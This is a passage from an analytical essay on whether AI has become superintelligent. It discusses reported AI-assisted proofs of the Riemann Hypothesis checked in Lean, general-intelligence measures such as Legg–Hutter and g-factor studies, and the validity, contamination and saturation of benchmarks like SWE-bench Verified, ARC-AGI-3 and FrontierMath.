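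Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa came up with the idea of attacking the equations through the force. Scientific American reports that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge had worked on this approach for about a year with Anthropic's models. In August they showed that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, can break down. OpenAI's announcement followed theirs within a day. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's in November.

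On October 6 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model, though Mehta gives the number as 719 in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, and Understanding AI reports 706 significant results. Many of the manuscripts came with computer-checked proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

On November 20 Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which he said he had found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which turns one complex number into another. The function equals zero at the negative even integers and at infinitely many other points, whose positions govern how irregularly the prime numbers are spaced. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all of those other points have a real part of exactly 1/2. Alpöge posted a four-page statement and about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for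 mathematical proofs, rather than a conventional paper.

### What a Lean check establishes

A Lean proof spells out every logical step. Most of Lean's software translates what people or AI models write into a minimal formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks the translation. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* compares the kernel to an auditor, who can check whether a business's accounts balance without knowing anything about the business.

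For this reason, it hardly matters who presents the proof. The kernel applies the same rules to a student's proof as to one from a company about to sell shares. The documentation for Comparator, a checking tool on Lean's package registry Reservoir, assumes that the proof comes from "a party trying to convince you". A skeptic writes the theorem in one file and leaves the proof blank, and the claimant supplies a second file with both the theorem and a proof. Comparator then checks whether the two theorems match and whether the proof uses only permitted axioms.

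Passing the checks would be much stronger evidence than a press release. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a valid proof would pass all the checks with probability 0.99 and an invalid one with probability 0.001, giving a likelihood ratio of 990. If the proof passed, someone who had given Alpöge a 5 percent chance of being right (odds of 1 to 19) should raise that to about 98 percent (odds of 990 to 19). The chief executive's announcement in the earlier example, with a likelihood ratio of 1.125, would have raised the same 5 percent to less than 6.

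Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published four conditions for claims of this kind on November 12: the formal statement must be the right one, and the code must compile, prove that exact statement, and not exploit a flaw in Lean. On November 21, the communities of Lean and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib, certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Alpöge's proof met all four. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same file, and two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the intended theorem.

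The condition about flaws in Lean was a real concern. In September, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), from Trail of Bits, described a bug that made Lean accept a bogus proof a few lines long. The bug affected stable versions up to 4.33.1, the version Alpöge's library used. A bug in one checker is unlikely to recur in another written by someone else in a different language, so Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran several. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives his results. One independent checker, written in Rust, accepted the full proof in 28 minutes, and another, called con-leche, also accepted it. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, con-leche comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, provided standard set theory is sound.

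Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. This isn't worrying, because the verdict came from the kernels rather than from Claude, and other people have reproduced it without him.

People still have to check that the formal statement means what the English one says, because a kernel will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. The short theorem here states that if the zeta function is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. (The exclusion of 1 is a technicality, since the function has no finite value there but Lean has to assign it one.) Alpöge could not have tailored this wording to his proof, because it was already in Mathlib. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that included it, and experts had since examined it. The code also proves a generalized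 Riemann hypothesis, but Sutherland points out that this covers only one family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

A proof checker cannot settle whether a theorem has been described accurately, which was the issue in a dispute over another OpenAI result. In October the company announced a proof that pure Yang–Mills theory, which underlies the physics of the strong nuclear force, exists, and presented this as part of another Millennium problem. After the Lean code came out, Peter Woit of Columbia University argued in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the theorem was too weak. The official problem accepts a weak kind of existence only if the prover also establishes further properties of the theory, and Woit thinks OpenAI proved only the weak kind. The physicists who released the code took a more favorable view.

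A Lean check doesn't supply understanding either. In August, dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean to formalize the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to do the same job, compiled the code himself and said that we learn nothing about mathematics from it, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Mathematicians should learn more from the Riemann proof, since there was no earlier one, but they have to extract the ideas first. Only 6.6 percent of the code contains the final argument, and the rest builds background theory, according to Jay (2026), *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*.

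Within a week, Luke Sernau and other Anthropic researchers had used Claude to cut the proof to about 76,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo checked the short version and is writing an explanation with help from three companies' AI models. His draft is 265 pages long and has gaps, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). In early December the Clay Institute had still not decided whether to award the prize, and its president said the rules dated from "a pre-AI era", according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

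### What Alpöge and Claude each contributed

The main source for who had which idea is Alpöge's own statement, summarized in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, since a proof checker can't verify this. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. That proof relies on a technique from calculus that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge says he found a substitute, a chain of mathematical transformations called theta lifts, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that his timeline of the steps covers October and November, ending on November 16.

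Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps and writes that it "far outpaced me near the finish line". He is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and he warns that his account of them, based on a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense".

This testimony deserves more caution than the theorem. Alpöge works for Anthropic, which listed its shares on the Nasdaq that same week, and giving Claude the credit helps sell Claude. But he also made the embarrassing admission that he had published a proof he did not fully understand. Brian Conrad of Stanford called this "frankly completely outrageous", as quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. Strogatz, who has no stake in the company, thought Alpöge had clearly played a central part in telling Claude which ideas to explore, and compared the pair to a skillful jockey on a very fast horse.

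An earlier attempt gives some support to Strogatz's view. In August Anthropic reported that Claude had set out to prove the hypothesis and had reached a smaller result, about what proportion of the zeros lie where Riemann expected. It tried 650 ideas that failed and delegated checks to 60 copies of itself, while the people in charge offered little more than encouragement, according to Scientific American. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard saw "no pathway" from those approaches to the full hypothesis. Three months later Claude had Stepanov's approach and a specialist to guide it, and the attempt succeeded. This suggests that the specialist's guidance mattered, but other differences may also explain the success. Alpöge used an internal version of Claude that may have been stronger, and he may have used far more computing power.

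A second proof, by a human, may weaken the case for calling Claude's result "superhuman". Also on November 20, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an incomplete draft of about 900 pages that he had written without AI over almost twelve years. Conrad, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, considers it credible and free of major gaps, and other mathematicians are still working through it. If it holds up, a person could prove the Riemann Hypothesis without AI, and Claude's advantage was speed. That would be evidence for what Bostrom calls speed superintelligence in one field, but it wouldn't show whether Claude can find mathematics that no human ever would.

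### How far mathematical ability reaches

The theorem-prover imagined earlier, which is better than any living mathematician but can't learn a job, no longer seems far-fetched. Some people think the Riemann proof shows much more than that. Understanding AI reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for more than twenty years, called the Riemann hypothesis the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as the "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI".

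Yudkowsky named his sign in advance, so nobody can accuse him of choosing it after the fact, but Hofstadter named chess in advance too. Whether the proof is strong evidence of superintelligence depends on how easily a system without broad superhuman ability could have found it with an expert's help. Mathematics favors such a system because proofs are verifiable tasks, meaning that a computer can check the results quickly. Claude can test a thousand attempted proofs in Lean and keep the one that works. A lawyer planning a negotiation or a novelist writing a book has no comparable way to check their work.

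Understanding AI raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. An example of this unevenness came in late November, when the newsletter thezvi judged, in the week after the proof, that AI models "remain remarkably bad" at writing.

The proof counts heavily against the belief that language models can only rearrange what people have already worked out. It is also better evidence of general capability than Deep Blue's victory was, because the same kind of model performs well at many other tasks. How much better the evidence is depends on what "general" means.

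### One number for intelligence

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter proposed a mathematical answer in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They score an agent, written π, by how well it does across all possible environments:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> × V(π, μ)

Each μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze, that a computer could simulate and that gives the agent rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ), the environment's complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The sum counts every environment, but each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. A chess machine scores badly because it gets little reward in almost every environment except chess.

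The ranking of agents depends on the weights. Suppose there are two environments, one that takes 3 bits to describe and one that takes 5, giving them weights of 1/8 and 1/32. One agent earns 1 in the simpler environment and 0 in the other, for a score of 0.125. A second agent earns 0.5 in the simpler environment and 1 in the other, for a score of 0.094, so the first agent is more intelligent by this measure. But the length of a program depends on the programming language. If another language reverses the two lengths, the first agent's score falls to 0.031 and the second's rises to 0.141, which reverses their ranking.

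Neither language is the correct one. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that the problem remains when one counts all environments, and concluded that this measure of intelligence is "entirely subjective". Nobody can work out the score exactly either, because no algorithm can compute K for every environment. The weights also have little to do with what people care about. A law firm would take an enormously long program to describe, so an agent's performance there would hardly affect its score.

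### Why scores on different tests rise together

Researchers who study real models have mostly looked for generality in the data. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) compared the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, and a single statistical factor accounted for much of the variation. Psychologists have found the same pattern in people for over a century and call the factor *g*, for general intelligence. Epoch AI relies on a similar pattern when it combines many benchmarks into one index.

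The correlations are useful because someone who knows a model's scores on ten tests can make a good guess about its score on an eleventh. A single underlying ability would produce such correlations, but they could also arise without one. Large cities tend to have better hospitals and better orchestras than small ones because they have more money and more people, not because surgery and violin playing are the same skill. Similarly, a company that can afford a larger model usually trains it on more text, more code and more mathematics, so all the scores rise together.

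The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that tests can correlate without any general ability if each one draws on many small, independent abilities and the tests share some of them. The number of factors is not settled for language models either. *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 29 models on 27 tasks and found that three factors fitted the data better than one. Many of the models in such studies are variants of a few originals, so 591 models provide much less evidence than 591 unrelated people would.

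A model's abilities can be very uneven even when scores on two tasks are perfectly correlated. Suppose the best human scores 100 in mathematics, and three successive models score 50, 100 and 150. The same models score 10, 15 and 20 at learning a job. The correlation is exactly 1, because every gain of 50 points in mathematics comes with a gain of 5 at learning. Yet the third model is superhuman at mathematics and still very bad at learning a job. A claim of superintelligence depends on how high each score is, which the correlation doesn't measure.

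A more direct test for a common ability would be to train a model on one skill and see whether unrelated skills improve. If training a model in mathematics also made it better at planning weddings, the case for one underlying ability would be much stronger.

### Ten abilities instead of one

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores ten abilities separately, each out of 10, and takes them from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, scores 27 out of 100, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scores 57 (corrected from 58 in the paper's first version).

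| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

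GPT-5's total score had more than doubled, but its score was still zero for storing long-term memories, an ability a new employee uses to get better at a job. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead because a system could score 90 and still have a kind of amnesia.

These scores are for models that are one and three years old, and newer ones would surely do better. But the Riemann proof could not raise the mathematics score, because GPT-5 already had all 10 points. The scale stops at the level of a well-educated adult, so it can measure how close a system is to AGI but not how far beyond it.

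A test for superintelligence would need a scale that extends higher and a rule for combining scores across abilities. Suppose there are again ten abilities and the best human scores 100 on each. System A scores 150 on nine and 20 on the tenth, while System B scores 110 on all ten.

| Test | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 137 | 110 |
| Lowest score | 20 | 110 |
| Share of abilities above 100 | 90% | 100% |
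| Share of abilities above 130 | 90% | 0% |

If the mean score has to exceed 100, both systems pass, and A does much better. If the lowest score has to exceed 100, only B passes. Counting the share of abilities above 100 is closest to Bostrom's wording, and by that measure A passes only if nine out of ten counts as "virtually all". Bostrom also requires a system to "greatly exceed" humans. If that means a score of at least 130, B doesn't meet the standard on any ability. So A may be too uneven to count as a superintelligence, and B is only slightly better than people.

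The mean is the worst of these tests for this purpose, because it lets brilliance in one field offset incompetence in another. It also depends on how finely the abilities are divided. If A's weak ability is learning and a psychologist splits it into five parts, each with a score of 20, A's mean drops from 137 to about 104 and its share above 100 drops from 90 to 64 percent, even though the system hasn't changed. The lowest score stays at 20, although finer divisions could reveal weaknesses in B that the original list had hidden.

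A could be at least as useful or as dangerous as B, because a person can make up for A's weak ability. Alpöge seems to have done this when he chose the approach and left the hardest steps to Claude. A company that employed A alongside ordinary people might achieve far more than one that employed B alone.

### The objection that intelligence has no single ladder

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine Wired, argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of nuts, which few people could do, but nobody considers squirrels smarter than humans. Riemer and Peter also deny that humans and machines are moving up a single scale of intelligence.

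The objection is right about System A. Whether A is more intelligent than a person depends on how we weigh its nine superhuman abilities against its one very poor one, and no fact about A settles how to weigh them. The objection is also right about Legg and Hutter's formula, which needs weights that nobody can justify.

It fails against System B, which beats the best human at everything on the list. The decathlon has the same distinction. Officials need a points table to rank a better javelin thrower against a better hurdler, and a different table could change the winner. An athlete who beat the world's best specialist in each of the ten events would win under any sensible table. Good's and Bostrom's definitions describe an intellect that surpasses humans in the same way.

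Kelly also argued that such an intellect is unlikely, because engineers have to make trade-offs and a machine that does everything tends to do each thing worse than a specialized one. That is often true when resources are fixed. But a data center can use millions of times as much power as a human brain, and a company can connect many specialized systems and sell them as one. Trade-offs may well make a superintelligence expensive, but they don't show that it would have to stay below human level at any task.

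A better version of the objection is that some fields have no agreed test of who is best. Chess has game results, and theorem proving has software that checks proofs. In writing, political judgment or friendship, competent judges disagree about which human is best, so they may never agree that a machine has surpassed that human. They already disagree about how well current models write. In the same issue of thezvi, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that it was hard to get good prose out of any model, while Dan Hendrycks, lead author of *A Definition of AGI*, called Google's newest one "great at writing".

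## What a benchmark score establishes

A benchmark fixes the tasks and the marking rule in advance, which avoids disputes about which model is best and makes scores easy to compare. But concluding from a high score that a model is superintelligent requires several further inferences.

### From a score to superiority over humans

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. Psychologists needed the idea because they cannot measure intelligence directly, as they can height. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) likewise treats the capabilities of language models as quantities that researchers can only estimate indirectly.

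Suppose a model scores 95 percent on a set of legal questions, and someone concludes from this that AI has surpassed human intelligence. The argument has four steps.

| Step | What can break it |
|---|---|
| The score shows that the model can do the tasks in the set | Wrong answer keys, faulty marking, or test software that helps or hinders the model |
| Doing those tasks shows skill in the whole field | The model saw the answers in training, or the tasks are a poor sample of the field |
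| Skill in that field shows general capability | The skill does not extend to other fields, or the test measures something other than its label |
| The capability exceeds that of humans | The people in the comparison were not the best, or the scale stops at human level |

Someone who gives each of the four steps an 80 percent chance of holding, assuming the earlier ones do, should give the conclusion only about a 41 percent chance.

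Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how well benchmark makers support such steps. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and found 2,189 that mentioned both benchmarks and language models in their titles or abstracts. An AI model cut these to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

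Of these papers, 78.2 percent define what they are trying to measure, but almost half of the definitions are contested. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks use complete real-world tasks. In 12.3 percent, all the tasks came from whatever data was easiest to get, and another 27.0 percent relied partly on such data. Choosing tasks this way can bias a test in ways that are hard to notice. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics contest that bans calculators, so the organizers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model that does well on those problems may still fail when the numbers are larger.

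Of the papers, 16.0 percent use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers often cannot tell whether a two-point lead is due to chance. Only 53.4 percent offer any evidence that the benchmark measures what it is meant to measure.

These figures are approximate. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, they agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review also leaves out benchmarks companies released without peer review, so it describes academic practice better than it describes the few tests companies quote when they launch a model.

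*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) goes too far when it concludes from the same review that the lack of evidence makes many benchmarks "largely useless, misleading, and guilty of overselling claims". An unchecked benchmark may still be accurate, although nobody should rely on its exact scores until someone has checked it. Three of the benchmarks cited most often in arguments about superintelligence have since had such checks.

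### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. The model receives a description of a bug and the code as it stood before the repair, and writes a change. Hidden tests then check whether the bug is gone and everything else still works. Three experts reviewed each problem before OpenAI published the set in August 2024, so it was better vetted than most benchmarks.

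OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified eighteen months later and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the problems. It had at least six software engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts.

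The engineers found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the 138 tasks. In 35.5 percent, the tests required a detail that wasn't in the description. For example, one set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, so a program that fixed the bug but gave the function another name failed. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

The 59.4 percent applies only to the problems that were hard for a strong model. It comes to 82 problems, or 16.4 percent of the 500. If the other problems were sound, a perfect programmer who had never seen the benchmark might have scored only about 84 percent, and the best models were already at 81. On any benchmark with faulty problems, models will solve the sound ones first, so the faulty ones will make up more and more of what is left.

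Faulty tests lower scores, but OpenAI also found contamination, which raises them because the model's training data included the test questions or their answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from the software's release history. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score rose in six months.

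OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every problem for up to 15 turns. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only one problem's ID number, reproduced details of the problem's wording and the official fix, including line numbers. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic also reproduced official fixes.

A contaminated model does produce code that passes the tests, so the first step of the argument holds. The second step fails because remembering an old repair is little evidence that a model can fix a bug nobody has fixed yet. ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, may show how much this matters. OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent, but noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 39 percent on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. The new cases may be harder, which would account for part of the drop.

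Better replacements are hard to make. NeuronFeed reports that OpenAI recommended a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro, and later found that about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken too.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small puzzle games with no instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting and seeing what happens. Human testers solved every game. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026, every frontier model it tested scored below 1 percent, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

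The score depends on how many moves a model needs. On each level, the foundation divides the number of moves in a human reference game by the model's number and squares the result:

level score = min(1, (human moves / AI moves)<sup>2</sup>)

A model that takes 20 moves where the human took 10 scores 0.25, and one that takes 100 scores 0.01. At launch, the human reference was the second-best of ten first-time players, so a model could score 50 percent without failing half the games. OpenAI estimated in July that the average human tester would have scored 48 percent on the public games.

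On one day in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that supplies a model's tools, memory and instructions during a test.

| Model and month (2026) | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, March | Standard | Unpublished | 0.37% |
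| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | Standard | Unpublished | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | Standard | Public | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | OpenAI's settings | Public | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, July | Standard | Unpublished | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Standard | Unpublished | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Provider Adapter | Unpublished | 99.9% |

The harnesses differ mainly in what the model can remember. OpenAI had already investigated this in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol did surprisingly badly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record of a game exceeded 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out its plan again before every move from a list of earlier moves and a few notes. When OpenAI kept the reasoning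 and summarized the old messages instead of deleting them, the score on the public games almost tripled.

Memory affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the model scored 96.7 percent in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort in the Standard harness. TNW also admits that it helped spread a misleading comparison between Astra's 99.9 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent. With both models in the same harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, which is still a very large gain for two models released within months of each other.

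The right score to use for Astra depends on the question. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models under the same conditions, and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with this harness. The higher score seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, since human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago.

Some harnesses do much more than restore a model's memory. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on a game that had a specially written harness and zero on an unfamiliar game. Much of the first score reflected the intelligence of the people who wrote the harness. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, therefore rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Strands Agents,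 which makes a harness, claims to have reached 99.95 percent with Claude Opus 5, which ARC Prize had scored at 30.2 percent. If that claim holds up, part of the apparent gap between Opus 5 and Astra is due to their harnesses.

ARC Prize called Astra's result a major milestone but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It had warned at the launch that a top score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same move in the same position always has the same result. Few problems outside a game are like that, so even a perfect score does not show that a system is generally capable.

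### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that the research organization Epoch AI commissioned from experts. Its hardest problems, in Tier 4, are research-level. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 percent, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). GPT-5 Pro later reached 13 percent and GPT-5.4 Pro 38 percent, and in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent. Epoch then declared the tier saturated.

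The problems changed in between. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that in May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath. After checking by hand, Epoch corrected or removed 42 percent of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7.

These errors can explain only a little of the rise. A score of 5 percent on 50 problems means two or three correct answers. Even if the 19 faulty problems had been impossible to get right at the launch, the best model would have solved only two or three of the 31 sound ones, which is still less than 10 percent.

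Contamination is a more serious worry, because OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of it. Before the correction, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 unpublished Tier 4 problems, along with their solutions, and Epoch held back the other 20. If OpenAI's models had done well by learning the answers, they should have done much better on the 28. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 percent of the problems OpenAI could see and 55 percent of those it couldn't. Similarly, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that Epoch had held back five of the eight problems GPT-5 Pro solved in two runs.

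On the easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52 percent of the problems OpenAI could see, against 42 percent of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant, so these comparisons can't rule out a small advantage. The argument is stronger for Astra, whose 97.6 percent corresponds to 40 of the 41 problems that are still unpublished. Even if all seven removed problems came from Epoch's private 20, 13 private problems remain, and Astra must have solved at least 12 of them because it missed only one problem in total. This assumes that Epoch hasn't given OpenAI access to more problems since.

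So Astra can almost certainly do the tasks in the set, but it is less clear how much this reveals about research mathematics. A model submits a short program that outputs its answer, often a whole number, and Epoch's software marks only the answer, not the argument behind it. A mathematician who guessed the right number would still have to prove it before publishing. The sample is also small. Even if the 41 problems were a random selection, 40 correct answers would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 87 percent. They are not random, because each problem had to have an answer a computer can check.

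### From separate fields to general capability

People often argue for general capability by pointing to high scores on tests with different names, such as reasoning, knowledge and coding. This argument works only if the tests measure different things. Readings from two bathroom scales should correlate more closely with each other than with readings from a tape measure. Researchers call the correlation between the scales convergent validity, and their weaker correlation with the tape measure discriminant validity.

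In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Two reasoning benchmarks ranked the models in much the same order, as they should. But a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark agreed about as closely, so the researchers learned little from the labels.

Even the way a benchmark is marked can matter more than its subject. Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks for reasoning, reading comprehension and the refusal of harmful requests. A shared format predicted similar model rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject. They also found that accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, tracks scores on reasoning tests more closely than scores on other bias tests. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there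 isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it misreads the question.

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analyzed 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks and found an average correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks. A single component accounted for 79.4 percent of the variation in scores, and the four benchmarks that imitate paid work did not form a separate group. A defender of benchmarks could argue that if all the tests measure much the same thing, that thing may be general ability.

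However, Zhu's second test gave a different result. He predicted each benchmark from the other eleven, once with a single general factor and once with three factors. Three factors predicted scores slightly better than one with the simple linear methods that fitted best, and worse with methods based on decision trees. Release dates also explained about half of the variation in the general factor. A growing general ability would explain this, but so would more training data in every subject.

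The defence is much stronger against the charge that the gains come from contamination. Leaked programming answers cannot teach a model to play an unpublished puzzle game or solve a mathematics problem that Epoch has never shown to anyone who trains models. Contamination could explain all the gains only if each test had leaked separately, including those whose owners kept the problems hidden, and it is far more likely that the models improved.

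*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) offers some further support. If leaks were the main reason for high scores, benchmarks with public questions should become useless sooner than those with private ones, but the paper found little difference. However, only four of the 60 benchmarks it studied were private, so the comparison is weak.

A more plausible suspicion is that companies train their models on tasks that resemble the test, which can raise scores even if no questions leak. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 raised the record on ARC-AGI-3 to about 30 percent but gained much less on Witness, a private set of similar puzzle games. Anthropic did not explain the jump, and The Decoder considers targeted training plausible. A model trained this way is better at the games, but perhaps at little else.

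Targeted training could hardly explain all the gains either, since they cover so many kinds of tasks. But the tasks are mostly short and self-contained, and each has a written answer or a rule for recognizing one. The benchmarks therefore support a claim of broad and rapid improvement on tasks of that kind. Finding out whether the improvement carries over to ordinary jobs requires data from workplaces.

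### The ceiling problem

A benchmark is saturated when the top models score so high that it can no longer separate them. Akhtar and colleagues found that 29 of their 60 benchmarks were saturated to a high degree, and that older ones were more often affected. They compare the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the expected error in that gap:

saturation = exp(−(gap / error)<sup>2</sup>)

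The result is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the error. Suppose the best model scores 90 percent on a test of 400 questions and the fifth-best scores 86. Akhtar and colleagues estimate the error as if the test had only 20 questions, the square root of 400, so that very large tests don't dominate their results. That gives an error of about 10 points and a saturation of 0.86, which they class as high. With all 400 questions, the error would be about 2 points and the saturation 0.05, which they class as low. This choice barely changes their ranking of the benchmarks, but it does change the "nearly half" figure.

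Saturation makes models hard to compare, but a test's ceiling is a worse problem for claims of superintelligence. The highest possible score usually corresponds to what the people who wrote the test can do. If the best lawyer in the world answers every question on an exam correctly, a machine that is just as good scores 100 percent, and so does a machine that is a thousand times better. Bostrom's definition requires a system to "greatly exceed" people, and no score on this exam could show that.

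ARC-AGI-3 has such a ceiling in its formula. A model that needs half as many moves as the human reference would score 4 on that level, but the formula caps the score at 1. ARC Prize could still compare the move counts directly. In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and on average 51.7 percent fewer. Benchmarks seldom measure such a margin. But the baseline was the median player among those who finished each level, and ARC Prize had recruited about 500 members of the public without regard to their skill at puzzles. Astra beat ordinary people by a wide margin, but how it compares with the best puzzle solvers is unknown.

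Counting moves or hours works because people can do it without being good at the task, but judging quality is harder. If the answer key is wrong, a candidate who gives the right answer loses a mark. This has happened to AI models in mathematics. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch found a fault in the marking of one Tier 4 problem in January 2026 and had to credit five OpenAI models or settings that had answered it correctly. Epoch also needed AI to help find the errors in a test that experts had written and vetted.

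### Tests without a human ceiling

The simplest way around the ceiling is to use problems that nobody has solved. Success then means that the machine did something no person had done. For example, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics. Someone still has to check the answer, so this works best where checking is much easier than solving. Failures also have to be counted, but companies announce the problems their models solve and rarely list the ones they tried and failed to solve. For a fair test, the testers would publish a list of open problems in advance, fix the computing budget, and report how many the system solved. Even then, it would be hard to judge how far the system surpasses people, because generations of experts have failed to solve some open problems, while others have attracted little interest.

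Head-to-head contests do produce a number for the margin. In chess and many other games, players have Elo ratings, which turn a difference in rating, D, into an expected share of the points:

expected share = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−D/400</sup>)

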